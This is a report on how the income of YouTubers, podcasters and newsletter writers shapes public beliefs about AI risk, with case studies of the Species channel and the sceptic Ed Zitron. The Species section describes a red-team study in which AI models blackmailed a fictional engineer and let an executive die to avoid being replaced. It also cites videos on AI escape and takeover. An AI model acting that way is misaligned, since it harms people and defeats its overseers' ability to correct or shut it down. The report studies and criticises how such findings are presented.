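# How audience-funded creators shape public and practitioner beliefs about AI risk

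## How creators are paid, and how payment could change what they say

An audience-funded creator is a person or small team whose income depends on an audience. The money comes either directly from the audience, through subscriptions and donations, or from advertisers and sponsors who pay to reach it. Most of these creators run YouTube channels, podcasts or email newsletters. Grant-funded creators, by contrast, live mainly on money from a foundation or nonprofit, though many people have both kinds of income.

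Many of these creators discuss AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. Its most disputed form is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Creators tend to frame the subject in one of three ways. Alarmed creators say advanced AI may cause catastrophe. Optimistic creators say AI's benefits outweigh the fears, which critics exaggerate. Sceptical creators say companies and commentators oversell what AI can do, so the hopes and the fears are both inflated.

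A creator's income matters here only if it changes which claims creators make or which claims spread. Those claims must then change the beliefs or actions of a voter, a student choosing a career, a legislator, or a practitioner (a person who works on AI, AI safety or AI policy). Either effect could occur without the other.

### How many people get news from creators

The best surveys cover news in general, not AI specifically, so they show little more than the size of the possible audience. In the 48-market survey used in the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), 27% of respondents got information each week from news creators (individuals or groups who publish mainly through social and video networks and have some impact on public debate). The figure rises to 46% for creators of any type, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute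 releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

The share is a little lower in the United States, where Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* found that 21% of adults regularly got news from influencers in August 2025, the same as a year earlier. The share was 38% among adults under 30 and 8% among those 65 and over. Matsa (2026), in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*, reported that one in five adults now regularly gets news on TikTok. Among adults under 30, the share is 39%, up from 9% in 2020.

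Podcast and newsletter use varies less with age. In a Pew survey of 5,166 US adults in August 2026, 32% said they get news from podcasts at least sometimes, 34% from email newsletters and 59% from social media (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). The podcast figure is up from 22% in 2020 but has not changed since 2025. Americans now spend slightly more of their spoken-word listening time on podcasts (40%) than on talk radio (39%), according to Edison Research figures cited in Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*.

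Creators reach more people than rely on them for news, though. Respondents overall in the Reuters Institute survey found creators more entertaining and easier to follow than traditional media, but less trustworthy. Only 15% of Americans said creators meet most or all of their news needs, and 3% used nothing else. So most people who hear a creator's claim about AI presumably hear other accounts too, which makes it hard to attribute their beliefs to the creator.

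### What each source of income rewards

Advertising is the default source of income for creators on YouTube. YouTube pays them 55% of its net revenue from the ads on their ordinary videos. For Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, YouTube allocates money from a common pool according to each creator's share of views, and the creator gets 45% of that allocation. YouTube also puts 30% of its net revenue from Premium, the subscription that removes ads, into a pool for creators. It divides this pool according to members' watch time and views, then applies the same 55% and 45% shares. If members watched only long videos, the makers of those videos would collect 16.5 cents of each dollar of net Premium revenue.

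YouTube creators earn ad revenue from views and watch time, the total minutes that viewers spend on a video. Their share of the revenue is the same whether a video predicts human extinction or mocks the prediction, and whether or not it is accurate. Angry viewers count as much as those who agree. Advertisers do care about content, however. In 2017 large companies pulled their ads after finding them next to extremist videos, and YouTube responded in January 2018 with stricter rules on which videos could earn money.

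The price of advertising also depends on who is watching. CPM (cost per mille), the price advertisers pay per thousand views, is higher for viewers with money to spend. The audience matters even more in sponsorship, where a sponsor pays the creator directly for a message inside the video or episode. The host usually delivers the message, so the sponsor is buying the audience's trust in the host as well as its attention. Marcus Abramovitch, who tried to measure the cost-effectiveness of videos about AI safety, gave the trading firm Jane Street as the extreme case. In the discussion of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch, 2025), Abramovitch said the firm pays millions to reach potential traders through channels such as Stand-up Maths and Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast, neither of which has an especially large audience. A host with that sort of sponsor can ignore the mass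 market, but would find it harder to ignore the opinion of a few thousand engineers and investors.

Subscriptions reward creators for keeping supporters. On Patreon, where supporters pay a creator monthly, the platform takes 10% from creators who published a page after 4 August 2025, according to Patreon's *Creator fees overview*. Older plans cost between 5% and 11%. A US card payment costs a further 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a creator on the 10% rate keeps roughly $4.05 of a $5 membership. If the supporter signs up in the iPhone app, Apple's 30% fee replaces the processing charge and the creator keeps about $3. On YouTube, creators keep 70% of channel memberships, or $3.50 out of $5.

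Few people pay for news podcasts or newsletters. Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* reports that 6% of US adults had paid for or donated to a news podcast in the past year, while 32% got news from podcasts at least sometimes. The share who had paid for newsletters was 7%, according to Pew Research Center's *Email newsletters as a source of news*. A creator who lives on subscriptions therefore answers to a minority of the audience, probably its keenest members, whose opinions on AI may differ from those of the rest.

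Grants replace the audience's wishes with the funder's. Abramovitch's formula makes this unusually explicit, because it sets out what a donor might want to buy:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message

"Audience quality" is how much the donor cares about reaching a video's particular viewers, and "fidelity" is how well an important message comes across. "Alignment" measures, from −1 to 1, how close the message is to the one the donor wants. In Abramovitch's example, a donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development and −1 to a video urging faster development, which would then count as harmful however many people enjoyed it. Abramovitch offered this as a tool for donors to adjust to their own values, and there's no evidence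 that foundations use it. But any funder with a goal must make a similar judgement, and a creator who hopes for renewed funding can guess what the funder wants to hear.

Most of the AI safety channels in the comparison weren't profitable and relied on donations. Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, told Abramovitch that it had received a total of about $4.4 million in grants. The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, was an exception and made money from sponsors and YouTube.

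### What a million views earn

Drew Spartz, who makes Species, a YouTube channel that warns about AI risk, gave rough prices in a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Advertising on long videos brought in about $3 to $10 per thousand views, or $3,000 to $10,000 per million. Sponsorship usually paid 5 to 10 times as much. Views of short videos were worth 10 to 100 times less for both advertising and sponsorship.

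| Income from one million views | Long video | Short video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | $3,000–10,000 | $30–1,000 |
| Sponsorship | $15,000–100,000 | $150–10,000 |

The sponsorship ranges are wide because they multiply one rough range by another. Spartz's own estimate for a long video with a million views was $30,000 to $70,000, "with wide error bars". These figures are one creator's impressions of the market, but they are consistent with another creator's earnings. In the comments on Abramovitch's post, Michaël Trazzi, who makes the podcast The Inside View, reported an average CPM of $14.80, the price advertisers pay per thousand plays that carry ads. After YouTube's cut, the creator receives about $8.14, which is within Spartz's range.

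Longer videos also earned Spartz more per view, though not in proportion to their length: about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. Spartz saw a much bigger gap between long-form and short-form videos, and thought it reasonable that a sponsorship on a long video with one million views would produce more sales than one on a short video with 100 million. Short-form creators, Spartz said, can hardly get their viewers to buy a product, let alone join a protest. Nobody in the discussion had measured this. Trazzi partly disagreed, noting that the most-watched TikTok clips on The Inside View's account ran for two minutes or more, and that about 15% of viewers finished the top one.

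A $5 monthly membership on Patreon is worth about $49 a year to the creator after fees, so between 60 and 205 such members would match the advertising income from a million views. Views don't convert into memberships at a fixed rate, but if one view in ten thousand led to a membership, a million views would yield 100 members and nearly $4,900 a year for as long as they stayed. Losing a hundred devoted supporters can reduce a creator's income as much as losing a million views, which is a good reason to expect subscription income to influence a creator differently from advertising.

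These figures may not be directly comparable with newer ones. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view the moment a video starts playing, according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Monetization Requirements 2027*, so a million views may now represent less viewing, and less money, than when Spartz was writing.

### Five routes from payment to content

The simplest way payment could change what creators say is through their choice of titles and topics. A creator publishes a video, sees how many people clicked and how long they stayed, and adjusts the title or picks the next subject accordingly. After a year of this, the channel can look quite different without the creator lying or changing their opinions. The effect on the public might still be large, because a careful account of AI risk reaches different people under a frightening title than under a dull one, and some of them read only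 the title.

Audience capture is a creator's gradual shift towards what the existing audience rewards, in topic, tone or opinion. Once something a creator said has attracted an audience, repeating it brings views, renewals and praise, while expressing doubts brings complaints and cancellations. The creator then says it more often and more strongly, which drives off the listeners who disliked it and leaves an audience less tolerant of doubt. A creator who hears mostly from people who agree may sincerely become more certain, so this process doesn't require cynicism at any stage.

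The rival explanation is selection, in which creators keep their views and audiences gather around creators they already agree with. A sceptical newsletter with sceptical readers looks the same from outside under either explanation. Pew Research Center found decent evidence that selection happens: 39% of people who regularly get news from influencers, and 52% of those aged 50 and over, call matching opinions or values a major reason for it. Yet 69% said they mostly come across such news by chance, which leaves much of the sorting to recommendation systems.

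Sponsors can influence content independently of the audience. A creator may avoid criticising a sponsor, or may never propose an episode that would offend it. A sponsor can also pay a creator to express a particular opinion, sometimes without viewers knowing. The conflict of interest is greater when an AI company sponsors a programme about AI than when a mattress company does, because the programme may be about the sponsor.

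The last route is survival, which can change what the public hears even if no creator changes their opinions. Suppose a hundred people with fixed opinions start channels about AI, and only the ten who earn a living from them are still publishing three years later. Income has then determined which opinions the public still hears. YouTube has announced that it will make it harder for new creators to qualify for a share of advertising revenue. From 1 February 2027, they will need 8,000 hours of qualified viewing in a year or 20 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days, double the old requirement according to NewscastStudio's *YouTube tightens Partner Program requirements, raises bar for Shorts monetization* (2026). Creators already in the programme will keep their place, but anyone with fewer than 10 million Shorts views in 90 days will lose their share of advertising revenue on Shorts.

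The price per view is a stronger filter than the threshold for long videos, and it keeps most small channels dependent on savings, a day job or a grant. If viewers watch a third of a 20-minute video on average, reaching 8,000 hours takes about 72,000 views, which at Spartz's rates would earn between $216 and $720, too little to support anyone. By contrast, *Is Patreon actually helping creators find new audiences?* (Owens, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that YouTube was offering popular channels millions of dollars for temporary exclusivity. Grants also affect which messages survive, by funding some that advertising alone would not support.

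### Telling audience capture from selection

There is good evidence, from outside the AI debate, that creators respond to changes in how they earn. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube "Adpocalypse"*, studied what video creators did on Patreon after YouTube tightened its advertising rules in January 2018. They began with a small model in which a creator divides a fixed amount of effort between the two platforms. Each unit of effort on YouTube earns *r*. On Patreon, creators do the most profitable work first, so the return starts at *ρ* and falls by one with each unit of effort *e* spent there. The creator moves effort to Patreon until the last unit earns the same on both platforms, when *ρ* − *e* = *r*, or *e* = *ρ* − *r*. If the rules lower *r*, effort on Patreon rises by the same amount.

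To test this, Andres and colleagues compared creators who used both sites with creators who used Patreon but never YouTube, from August 2017 to August 2018. The new rules did not apply to the second group, so any change seen only in the first group probably came from those rules. Creators who used both sites gained members and posted more for paying subscribers. The titles of their subscriber-only posts also became more toxic, as scored by software from Google and its sister company Jigsaw.

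That shows that money changes what creators publish, but it doesn't quite show audience capture. Toxicity in a title is not an opinion, and creators may simply have moved material to Patreon that they could no longer profitably put on YouTube. The model can't settle the question because it assumes that each creator's audience has a preferred level of toxicity and that the creator is penalized for straying from it.

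The design is the valuable part, and it would also work for AI risk. Researchers could compare creators who published one alarmed video each, of similar quality and at about the same time, but whose videos differed in how popular they became. Under selection, the lucky creators gain viewers and go on saying what they would have said anyway. Under audience capture, their later videos become more alarmed while those of the unlucky creators do not, and the change is greatest among those who most need the income. The comparison group is necessary because AI has advanced so quickly that an honest observer with no audience might have become more alarmed over the same months. Comparing one creator's earlier and later videos cannot separate the audience's influence from that of the news.

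Where no such comparison exists, a creator's dated record is the next best evidence. If someone held the same position in papers or posts from before they were paid, payment probably didn't change their opinion, though their tone and choice of topics may still have shifted. It also helps to know what happened after the creator posted something the audience disliked. Cancellations show that the pressure exists, but only the creator's later posts can show whether they gave in to it.

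## The YouTube channel Species: how a change of title found ten million viewers

Drew Spartz of the YouTube channel Species credits a one-word title change with turning a flop into a video with 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The video covered an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It drew few viewers until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". He told the story in Berkeley, California, to creators finishing an eight-week fellowship on covering AI.

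The new title was "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". Social Discovery's listing of the channel's videos, *Species*, dates it to 1 October 2025. No earlier video on the channel had come close to 10 million views. A copy of the channel page from August 2025 showed 73,400 subscribers and about 5.5 million views for the 12 newest videos combined. The channel now has more than 300,000 subscribers. At the rates Spartz quotes for long videos, 10 million views would earn $30,000 to $100,000 from advertising. According to *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, all the videos he had made by September 2025 had cost him about $100,000, excluding his own time.

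The account comes from Spartz himself and includes no view count for the first title. It is also unclear whether he changed the thumbnail at the same time. Creators often retitle failing videos and are more likely to tell an audience about the attempts that worked.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic first ran the blackmail test on its own model, Claude Opus 4. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or threatening to expose the engineer. It made the threat in most runs.

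In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, each model worked as an email agent with a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

The word "murder" comes from a separate scenario, in which a company executive's life depended on an emergency alert that the model could cancel. Most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's.

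The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real workplace would usually offer another option. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and thought its combination of events even less likely than the one in the blackmail test. They still took the results seriously because models from rival companies behaved so similarly that no single company's methods seemed to be at fault.

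### What the title got right and what it left out

"Murder" is a defensible word for deliberately cancelling the alert that would have saved someone. Spartz used it, as did New Atlas in the headline of *AI goes full HAL* and Lawfare in its summary of the study. Nolan had reported the finding more than three months before the date on the video, so it wasn't obscure by October, although the Inquirer describes it as a detail that Spartz found buried in Anthropic's paper.

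The word "literally" is misleading because the executive was fictional and no AI had control of a real person's emergency alert. "It Begins" adds to the problem by presenting a laboratory result as the first event in something already under way. Someone who saw only the title could reasonably conclude that an AI had tried to kill a real person. Spartz had also replaced the scenario the researchers considered more plausible with one they considered less plausible, so the successful title advertised the weaker evidence.

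People who watched the video learned more than its title told them. Early in the video, according to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), Spartz calls the study an "experimental sting operation". He reports that an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. He also gives figures relevant to the objection that the models were only playing along with a story. Claude resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it believed the scenario was real, and 6.5% of the time when it believed it was in a test.

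But Spartz also tells viewers that the researchers "didn't bias the models in any way" and that the prompts were "totally neutral". He may have meant that nobody instructed the models to do harm, but the researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless options. This is probably the most important fact for judging what the results imply about AI in ordinary use. Spartz mentions a "safe and controlled setting" only in the closing lines. He estimates that viewers watch 30–35% of a Species video on average, so most of them probably never heard it.

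### How YouTube chooses between titles

According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, creators can now test up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two on the same video. YouTube shows all the versions over the same period of up to two weeks, then keeps the one that produced the most watch time. If there is no clear winner, it keeps the first version the creator uploaded.

Spartz probably had to change his title by hand. WeRSM's *YouTube Creators Can Now A/B Test Multiple Video Titles* reports that YouTube first gave title tests to a small group of creators. Bizz Buzz's *YouTube Introduces A/B Testing for Video Titles and Thumbnails* (2025) dates the wider release to December 2025, about two months after the date on Spartz's video. Changing a title by hand is a much poorer experiment than an A/B test, because viewers of the second title may differ from viewers of the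 first. They may have come from search instead of the home page, or the subject may have been in the news that week.

Click-through rate is the share of impressions (occasions when YouTube shows someone the title and thumbnail) that lead to a view. Half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. When YouTube tests titles, though, a high click-through rate isn't enough to win, because what counts is:

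Watch time per impression = click-through rate × average minutes watched

Suppose a plain title has a click-through rate of 4% and its viewers stay for six minutes on average, which gives 0.24 minutes of viewing per impression. If a more alarming title has a rate of 8% and its viewers stay for five minutes, it gets 0.40 minutes and wins. But if those viewers feel cheated and leave after two and a half minutes, it gets only 0.20 and loses, despite having twice the click-through rate.

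Recommendation works in a similar way, though with many more signals. YouTube shows a video to some people, observes whether they click and how long they stay, and uses this to decide who else might want it. YouTube's answer to whether a new title changes a video's ranking is "Maybe", because the system responds to viewers' behaviour and not to the edit itself. A better title can therefore increase both the share of impressions that lead to clicks and the number of impressions, so a video that had stalled may start to spread. Click-through usually falls as a video spreads beyond the channel's fans, and a YouTube director told PPC Land, a marketing news site, that no single metric is a good indicator of value.

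YouTube advises creators against sensational titles that misrepresent a video, and says clickbait tends to lose viewers quickly and so gets fewer recommendations. That penalty depends on viewers noticing that the title is misleading. If someone clicks on "literally attempted murder", watches for ten minutes and believes the claim, they add as much watch time as someone who watches for ten minutes and comes away well informed.

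### Do negative words get more clicks?

The best evidence on how wording affects clicks comes from Upworthy, a website that helped invent clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random. Only the wording differed, so it caused any reliable difference in clicks.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. Filtering left 12,448, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million impressions. They used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by about 1%.

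These changes are relative and small. At Upworthy's average click-through rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%. The same 2.3% increase would give a video on course for 100,000 views another 2,300. YouTube's recommendations could magnify a small advantage, but 2.3% is far too small to explain how a flop reached 10 million views. The finding also may not apply to Spartz's change. If the dictionary counts both "blackmail" and "murder" as negative, the number of negative words stayed the same, and Robertson and colleagues' estimate would predict no change.

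The results for particular emotions are even harder to reconcile with the idea that fear sells. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but these words slightly reduced them. Sadness increased clicks by about as much as fear reduced them, and anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggested that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share publicly than when they decide what to read privately. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the finding in its title, which fits that suggestion, though the study concerns negativity in general rather than fear.

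*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) examined how much wording matters overall. The researchers built a statistical model that used features such as emotional words, pronouns and length to predict which of two headlines for the same story had done better. It was right for 54% of 24,333 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its best result for any group of pairs was 58%. Negative words helped, as Robertson and colleagues had found, but both teams used the same Upworthy archive, so this is not an independent replication.

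Tests on video are harder to interpret. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (2026) compared the sentiment of titles with view counts for 2,631 short clips about an election in Tokyo. But the clips differed in content as well as title, and a correlation across clips can't separate the effects of the two. YouTube already has the ideal data. It says creators have used its thumbnail test more than 15 million times since 2023.

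### Alarming titles that failed

Spartz's first title was hardly soothing. A chatbot that resorts to blackmail is an alarming subject, and the video still flopped. His older videos show how little alarm alone predicts. These are some of the view counts on the channel page in August 2025:

| Title | Views | Age of video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover | 2,860,000 | 2 months |
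| Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029 | 670,000 | 4 months |
| It Begins: AI Is Now Improving Itself | 380,000 | 13 days |
| Researchers Caught Their AI Model Trying to Escape | 79,000 | 5 months |
| 2025: The Year AI Became Self-Aware | 27,000 | 6 months |

The 2029 video, about AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people), has the mildest title here. It had more than eight times as many views as the video about a model trying to escape. The channel was growing, which favored newer videos, but the two came out only about a month apart, so growth can't fully explain the difference.

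*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) studied the titles and descriptions of 157 popular YouTube videos about AI. Videos described with words about creative, entertaining and practical uses tended to have more views, likes and comments. Those described with technical and future-oriented words tended to have fewer subscribers and a lower score on the study's "relevance index", which combined views, likes, comments and subscribers. Omeonga wa Kayembe suggested that viewers prefer current, tangible subjects to distant possibilities.

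This is decent but not strong evidence that other themes compete strongly with alarm for attention. Videos about conscious AI and unregulated technology also drew many views and comments, and ethical and existential risk was the second most common theme, with 23 videos. The sample included only videos that already scored well on the index, so it can't show what separates successes from failures. With 2,001 keywords and only 157 videos, some of the correlations probably arose by chance. The most popular Species video in August 2025 was also extremely future-oriented.

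### From research findings to takeover stories

Spartz has since shifted from covering the AI industry towards narrative videos, some of which imagine how superhuman AI could take over the world. He told the audience in Berkeley that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Later titles on Species include "POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover" and "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario".

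The move looks like audience capture in topic and tone. The channel had published takeover scenarios before, and one of them accounted for about half the views of its 12 newest videos in August 2025, so Spartz was doing more of what had already worked. There's no sign that the audience changed his opinions. Before the channel had many viewers, it had already published a video called "Why Experts Worry We're 2 Years From An 'AI Black Death'", one of its earliest.

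It's also hard to say how much the money mattered. Spartz wants people to worry about AI, so he would have had good reason to choose the more popular title even if YouTube had paid him nothing. The clearest test would be whether he would choose a title that brought in more viewers but made them less worried, and he has not described facing that choice.

Fiction removes the safeguard of a source that viewers can check. A viewer who doubts the murder video can look up Anthropic's study and find the researchers' caveats, but a story about an AI civil war has no such study behind it, even if the title presents it as realistic.

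People usually defend striking titles by saying that they bring viewers to accurate information they would otherwise miss. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research and spoke at the same event, made a related argument. People outside AI safety don't understand its technical vocabulary, he said, but when he tells strangers "I think we might all die", they want to hear more. On this view, a careful video does no good if nobody watches it, and Spartz found an audience for material that had already failed under a less striking title.

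This defence has some merit, because the video explains real research and many of its viewers had probably never heard of the study. But it works only if the content corrects the title, and this video repeated part of the exaggeration. The defence also ignores everyone who saw the title and didn't click. If the video's click-through rate was between 2% and 10%, and most of its views came from impressions on YouTube, then 10 million views required 100 million to 500 million impressions. Someone would have seen the claim that an AI had literally attempted murder and scrolled past on at least 90 million occasions. Those people saw only the title and, unlike a stranger talking with Ladish, couldn't ask what it meant.

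Spartz also may not have needed the exaggeration. He compared "murder" with "blackmail", but did not report trying an accurate title about the lethal scenario, such as "Most AI Models Let a Man Die in a Safety Test". Such a title might have done just as well, and he could now check this with YouTube's own test.

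## Sceptical newsletters and podcasts, and whether paying audiences hold creators to a position

A newsletter writer who sells subscriptions needs the same people to pay again each month, whereas a YouTube channel such as Species can replace viewers it loses. If audience capture happens at all, it should happen to writers who depend on renewals, and some of the best-known AI sceptics earn part of their living from subscriptions.

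### Ed Zitron's income and argument

Ed Zitron writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and hosts the podcast Better Offline. The newsletter grew from 22,000 subscribers to more than 49,250 during 2024, according to his year-end note, *Thank You*. By October 2025 it had passed 80,000, according to a WIRED profile that Tsai quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026). Many of the essays are free, and a paid subscription costs $7 a month or $70 a year. If 5% of 80,000 subscribers paid the annual price, he would collect $280,000 a year before fees.

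Zitron has income besides newsletter subscriptions. Cool Zone Media, a podcast company, recruited him because of the newsletter, and he sold a book to Penguin Random House. He also runs a public relations firm whose clients are mostly technology companies, including some in AI (Longreads, 2025). He told WIRED that his attacks on the AI industry had not lost the firm any business. He could therefore probably get by after losing many subscribers, so he depends less on their approval than a writer with no other job.

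But the subscription commits Zitron to his position in another way. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), he offers paying readers a newsletter that "dives deep into the finances of the AI bubble", a description that only fits if there is a bubble. If he decided that there wasn't one, he would have to offer subscribers a different product.

His argument is mainly about money. On the Newcomer Podcast episode *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (June 2026), he said there was "no ROI in AI", meaning no return on what customers spend. AI companies measure use in tokens, short chunks of text, but many customers pay a flat subscription. Zitron estimated that each dollar of a subscription buys $8 to $13.50 worth of tokens. In an extreme case, he said, some people paying $39 a month for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding tool, had used $1,500 to $3,000 worth, or 38 to 77 times what they paid.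 In his view, customers have judged AI at a price that can't last, and many will give it up when they have to pay the full price. Zitron calls this a deliberate con by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The host, Eric Newcomer, who also runs an AI conference, had two good objections. Customers who complain about a price rise evidently want the product, and older models keep getting cheaper. Zitron replied that newer models use more tokens, so a lower price per token need not mean a lower bill. Both could be right, because:

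Cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

If the price per token fell by 90% while a model used three times as many tokens on a task, the task would cost 30% of what it did before. Zitron's argument holds only if token use grows faster than prices fall.

He also doubts the technology itself. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that nobody can rely on a model to do the same thing more than once. He accepts that models can write some code, but thinks people exaggerate how much and how well.

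### How Zitron's predictions turned out

Dan Luu, a programmer whose blog takes donations through Patreon, checked Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the essays it linked to, and dropped any predictions that could not be disproved. The sample is not random, and Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron's work, but several of the claims are easy to check.

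The clearest example is Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google forecast that it would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

The strength of Zitron's language matters as well as his error. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A forecaster who had given Gemini a 30% chance would score 0.49, and one who had given it 1% would score 0.98. Zitron gave no percentage, but his wording suggests one closer to 1%.

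In a talk in November 2024, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu's figures for revenue growth over the same period a year earlier give little support to that:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
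| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

Meta's operating profit is the only series that partly supports Zitron's view. Its growth slowed from 48% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 and 10% in the first half of 2026, so the company's costs have recently been rising faster than its sales. But its profit is still growing, so the company is far from dying.

Zitron's forecast closest to his business came on 22 December 2025, when he sent paying subscribers an essay called "How The AI Bubble Bursts In 2026". In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, according to Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). On 20 November 2026, with the bubble still intact, Zitron complained in *Premium* (2026) that anyone who calls a bubble early hears that being early is the same as being wrong. He has a point, since a crash in 2028 would vindicate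 much of his financial analysis, though the essay's title would still have the wrong year.

His claims about capability are less likely to prove right later. In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu's counterexample from 2026 is a new text search engine that he produced with a few minutes of human effort and thinks would once have cost millions of dollars in engineers' pay.

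Zitron has revised his position a little. By Luu's account, he admitted some limited improvement in mid-2026. He also wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", while standing by the prediction he was discussing, and Luu found fewer dated forecasts after that. Giving fewer dates makes his predictions harder to disprove, but not more accurate. He is still clearly a sceptic, and his 2026 essays include *AI Is Slowing Down* (June) and *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (August).

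Some of Zitron's critics have been careless too. A popular Reddit post counted his prediction as a failure because OpenAI had not collapsed within two years, but Luu checked the essay and found that Zitron had predicted either a collapse or much more fundraising. OpenAI raised the money. Luu left this forecast out of the scoring because a company that loses money has hardly any other choice.

### How Zitron's readers responded

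Luu read every major discussion of Zitron he could find on two programmers' forums. Defenders often said that critics never address Zitron's points, sometimes in threads where critics had already done so. Others denied that Zitron had made the failed predictions, or said he was merely early. After Luu published, a fair number of people wrote to him claiming that models had not improved since 2023 or 2024. Those who wrote in are the keenest readers, and they may have believed this before they read Zitron.

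A June 2026 Hacker News thread gives a better idea of what Zitron's readers value. One commenter found his financial analysis logical but admitted to not knowing enough to tell whether it was correct. Another, who loves coding and resents what AI companies have done to it, wanted more people to insult those companies' executives. Commenters also disagreed about the cause of Zitron's tone. One described audience capture, suggesting that he had found the attitude "plays well" with subscribers. Another described selection, replying that creators do best by being themselves because people who want something else already follow somebody else.

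### Do extinction warnings help AI companies?

Zitron says that AI companies sell what their products might do one day instead of what they do now. Other sceptics apply the same reasoning to extinction risk. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, the technology journalist Karl Bode published a fierce reply, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026). He called the press's interest in doomsday a misdirection from the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer work. Bode, whose essay opens with a request for paid subscriptions, blamed media that depend on advertising and engagement for spreading the panic.

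Bode thinks AI is dangerous. He expects people to misuse it for weapons and attacks on energy grids, and companies to use it to deny health care and weaken unions. But he objects that there is no evidence software is about to gain "full human awareness" and wipe people out. The case for extinction risk doesn't depend on awareness, however. A system could pursue a harmful goal very capably without being conscious, just as the hacking tools Bode worries about can do damage without it.

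Serazio, a professor of communication, makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that Coxon and others may sincerely believe their warnings and that the risks may be real. But he thinks the warnings still help to sell a technology with enormous costs and an unproven business model, because investors will pay more for something that sounds powerful enough to end civilization.

His own research fits this only partly. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so AI companies seem to promote convenience rather than doom in their paid advertising. The warnings could still impress investors, but that would need separate evidence. A reader of *Dear AI Companies*, an essay on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, raised the further difficulty that fossil fuel companies concealed the harm their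 products did. But the reader still thought AI companies were advertising harm for the same purpose, to raise their share prices. A warning that raises share prices can still be true.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes the newsletter Marcus on AI, doubts AI's abilities without dismissing its dangers. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems, and told the US Senate that May that AI needed much stronger oversight. His best-known forecast is the title of a March 2022 article in the magazine Nautilus, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Models then improved enormously. Marcus has since argued that much of the progress came from combining neural networks with older techniques, such as running code, which he had long recommended. This is a reasonable defence of his account of how AI would advance, but not of the title, which most readers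 would have taken to mean that progress was about to stall.

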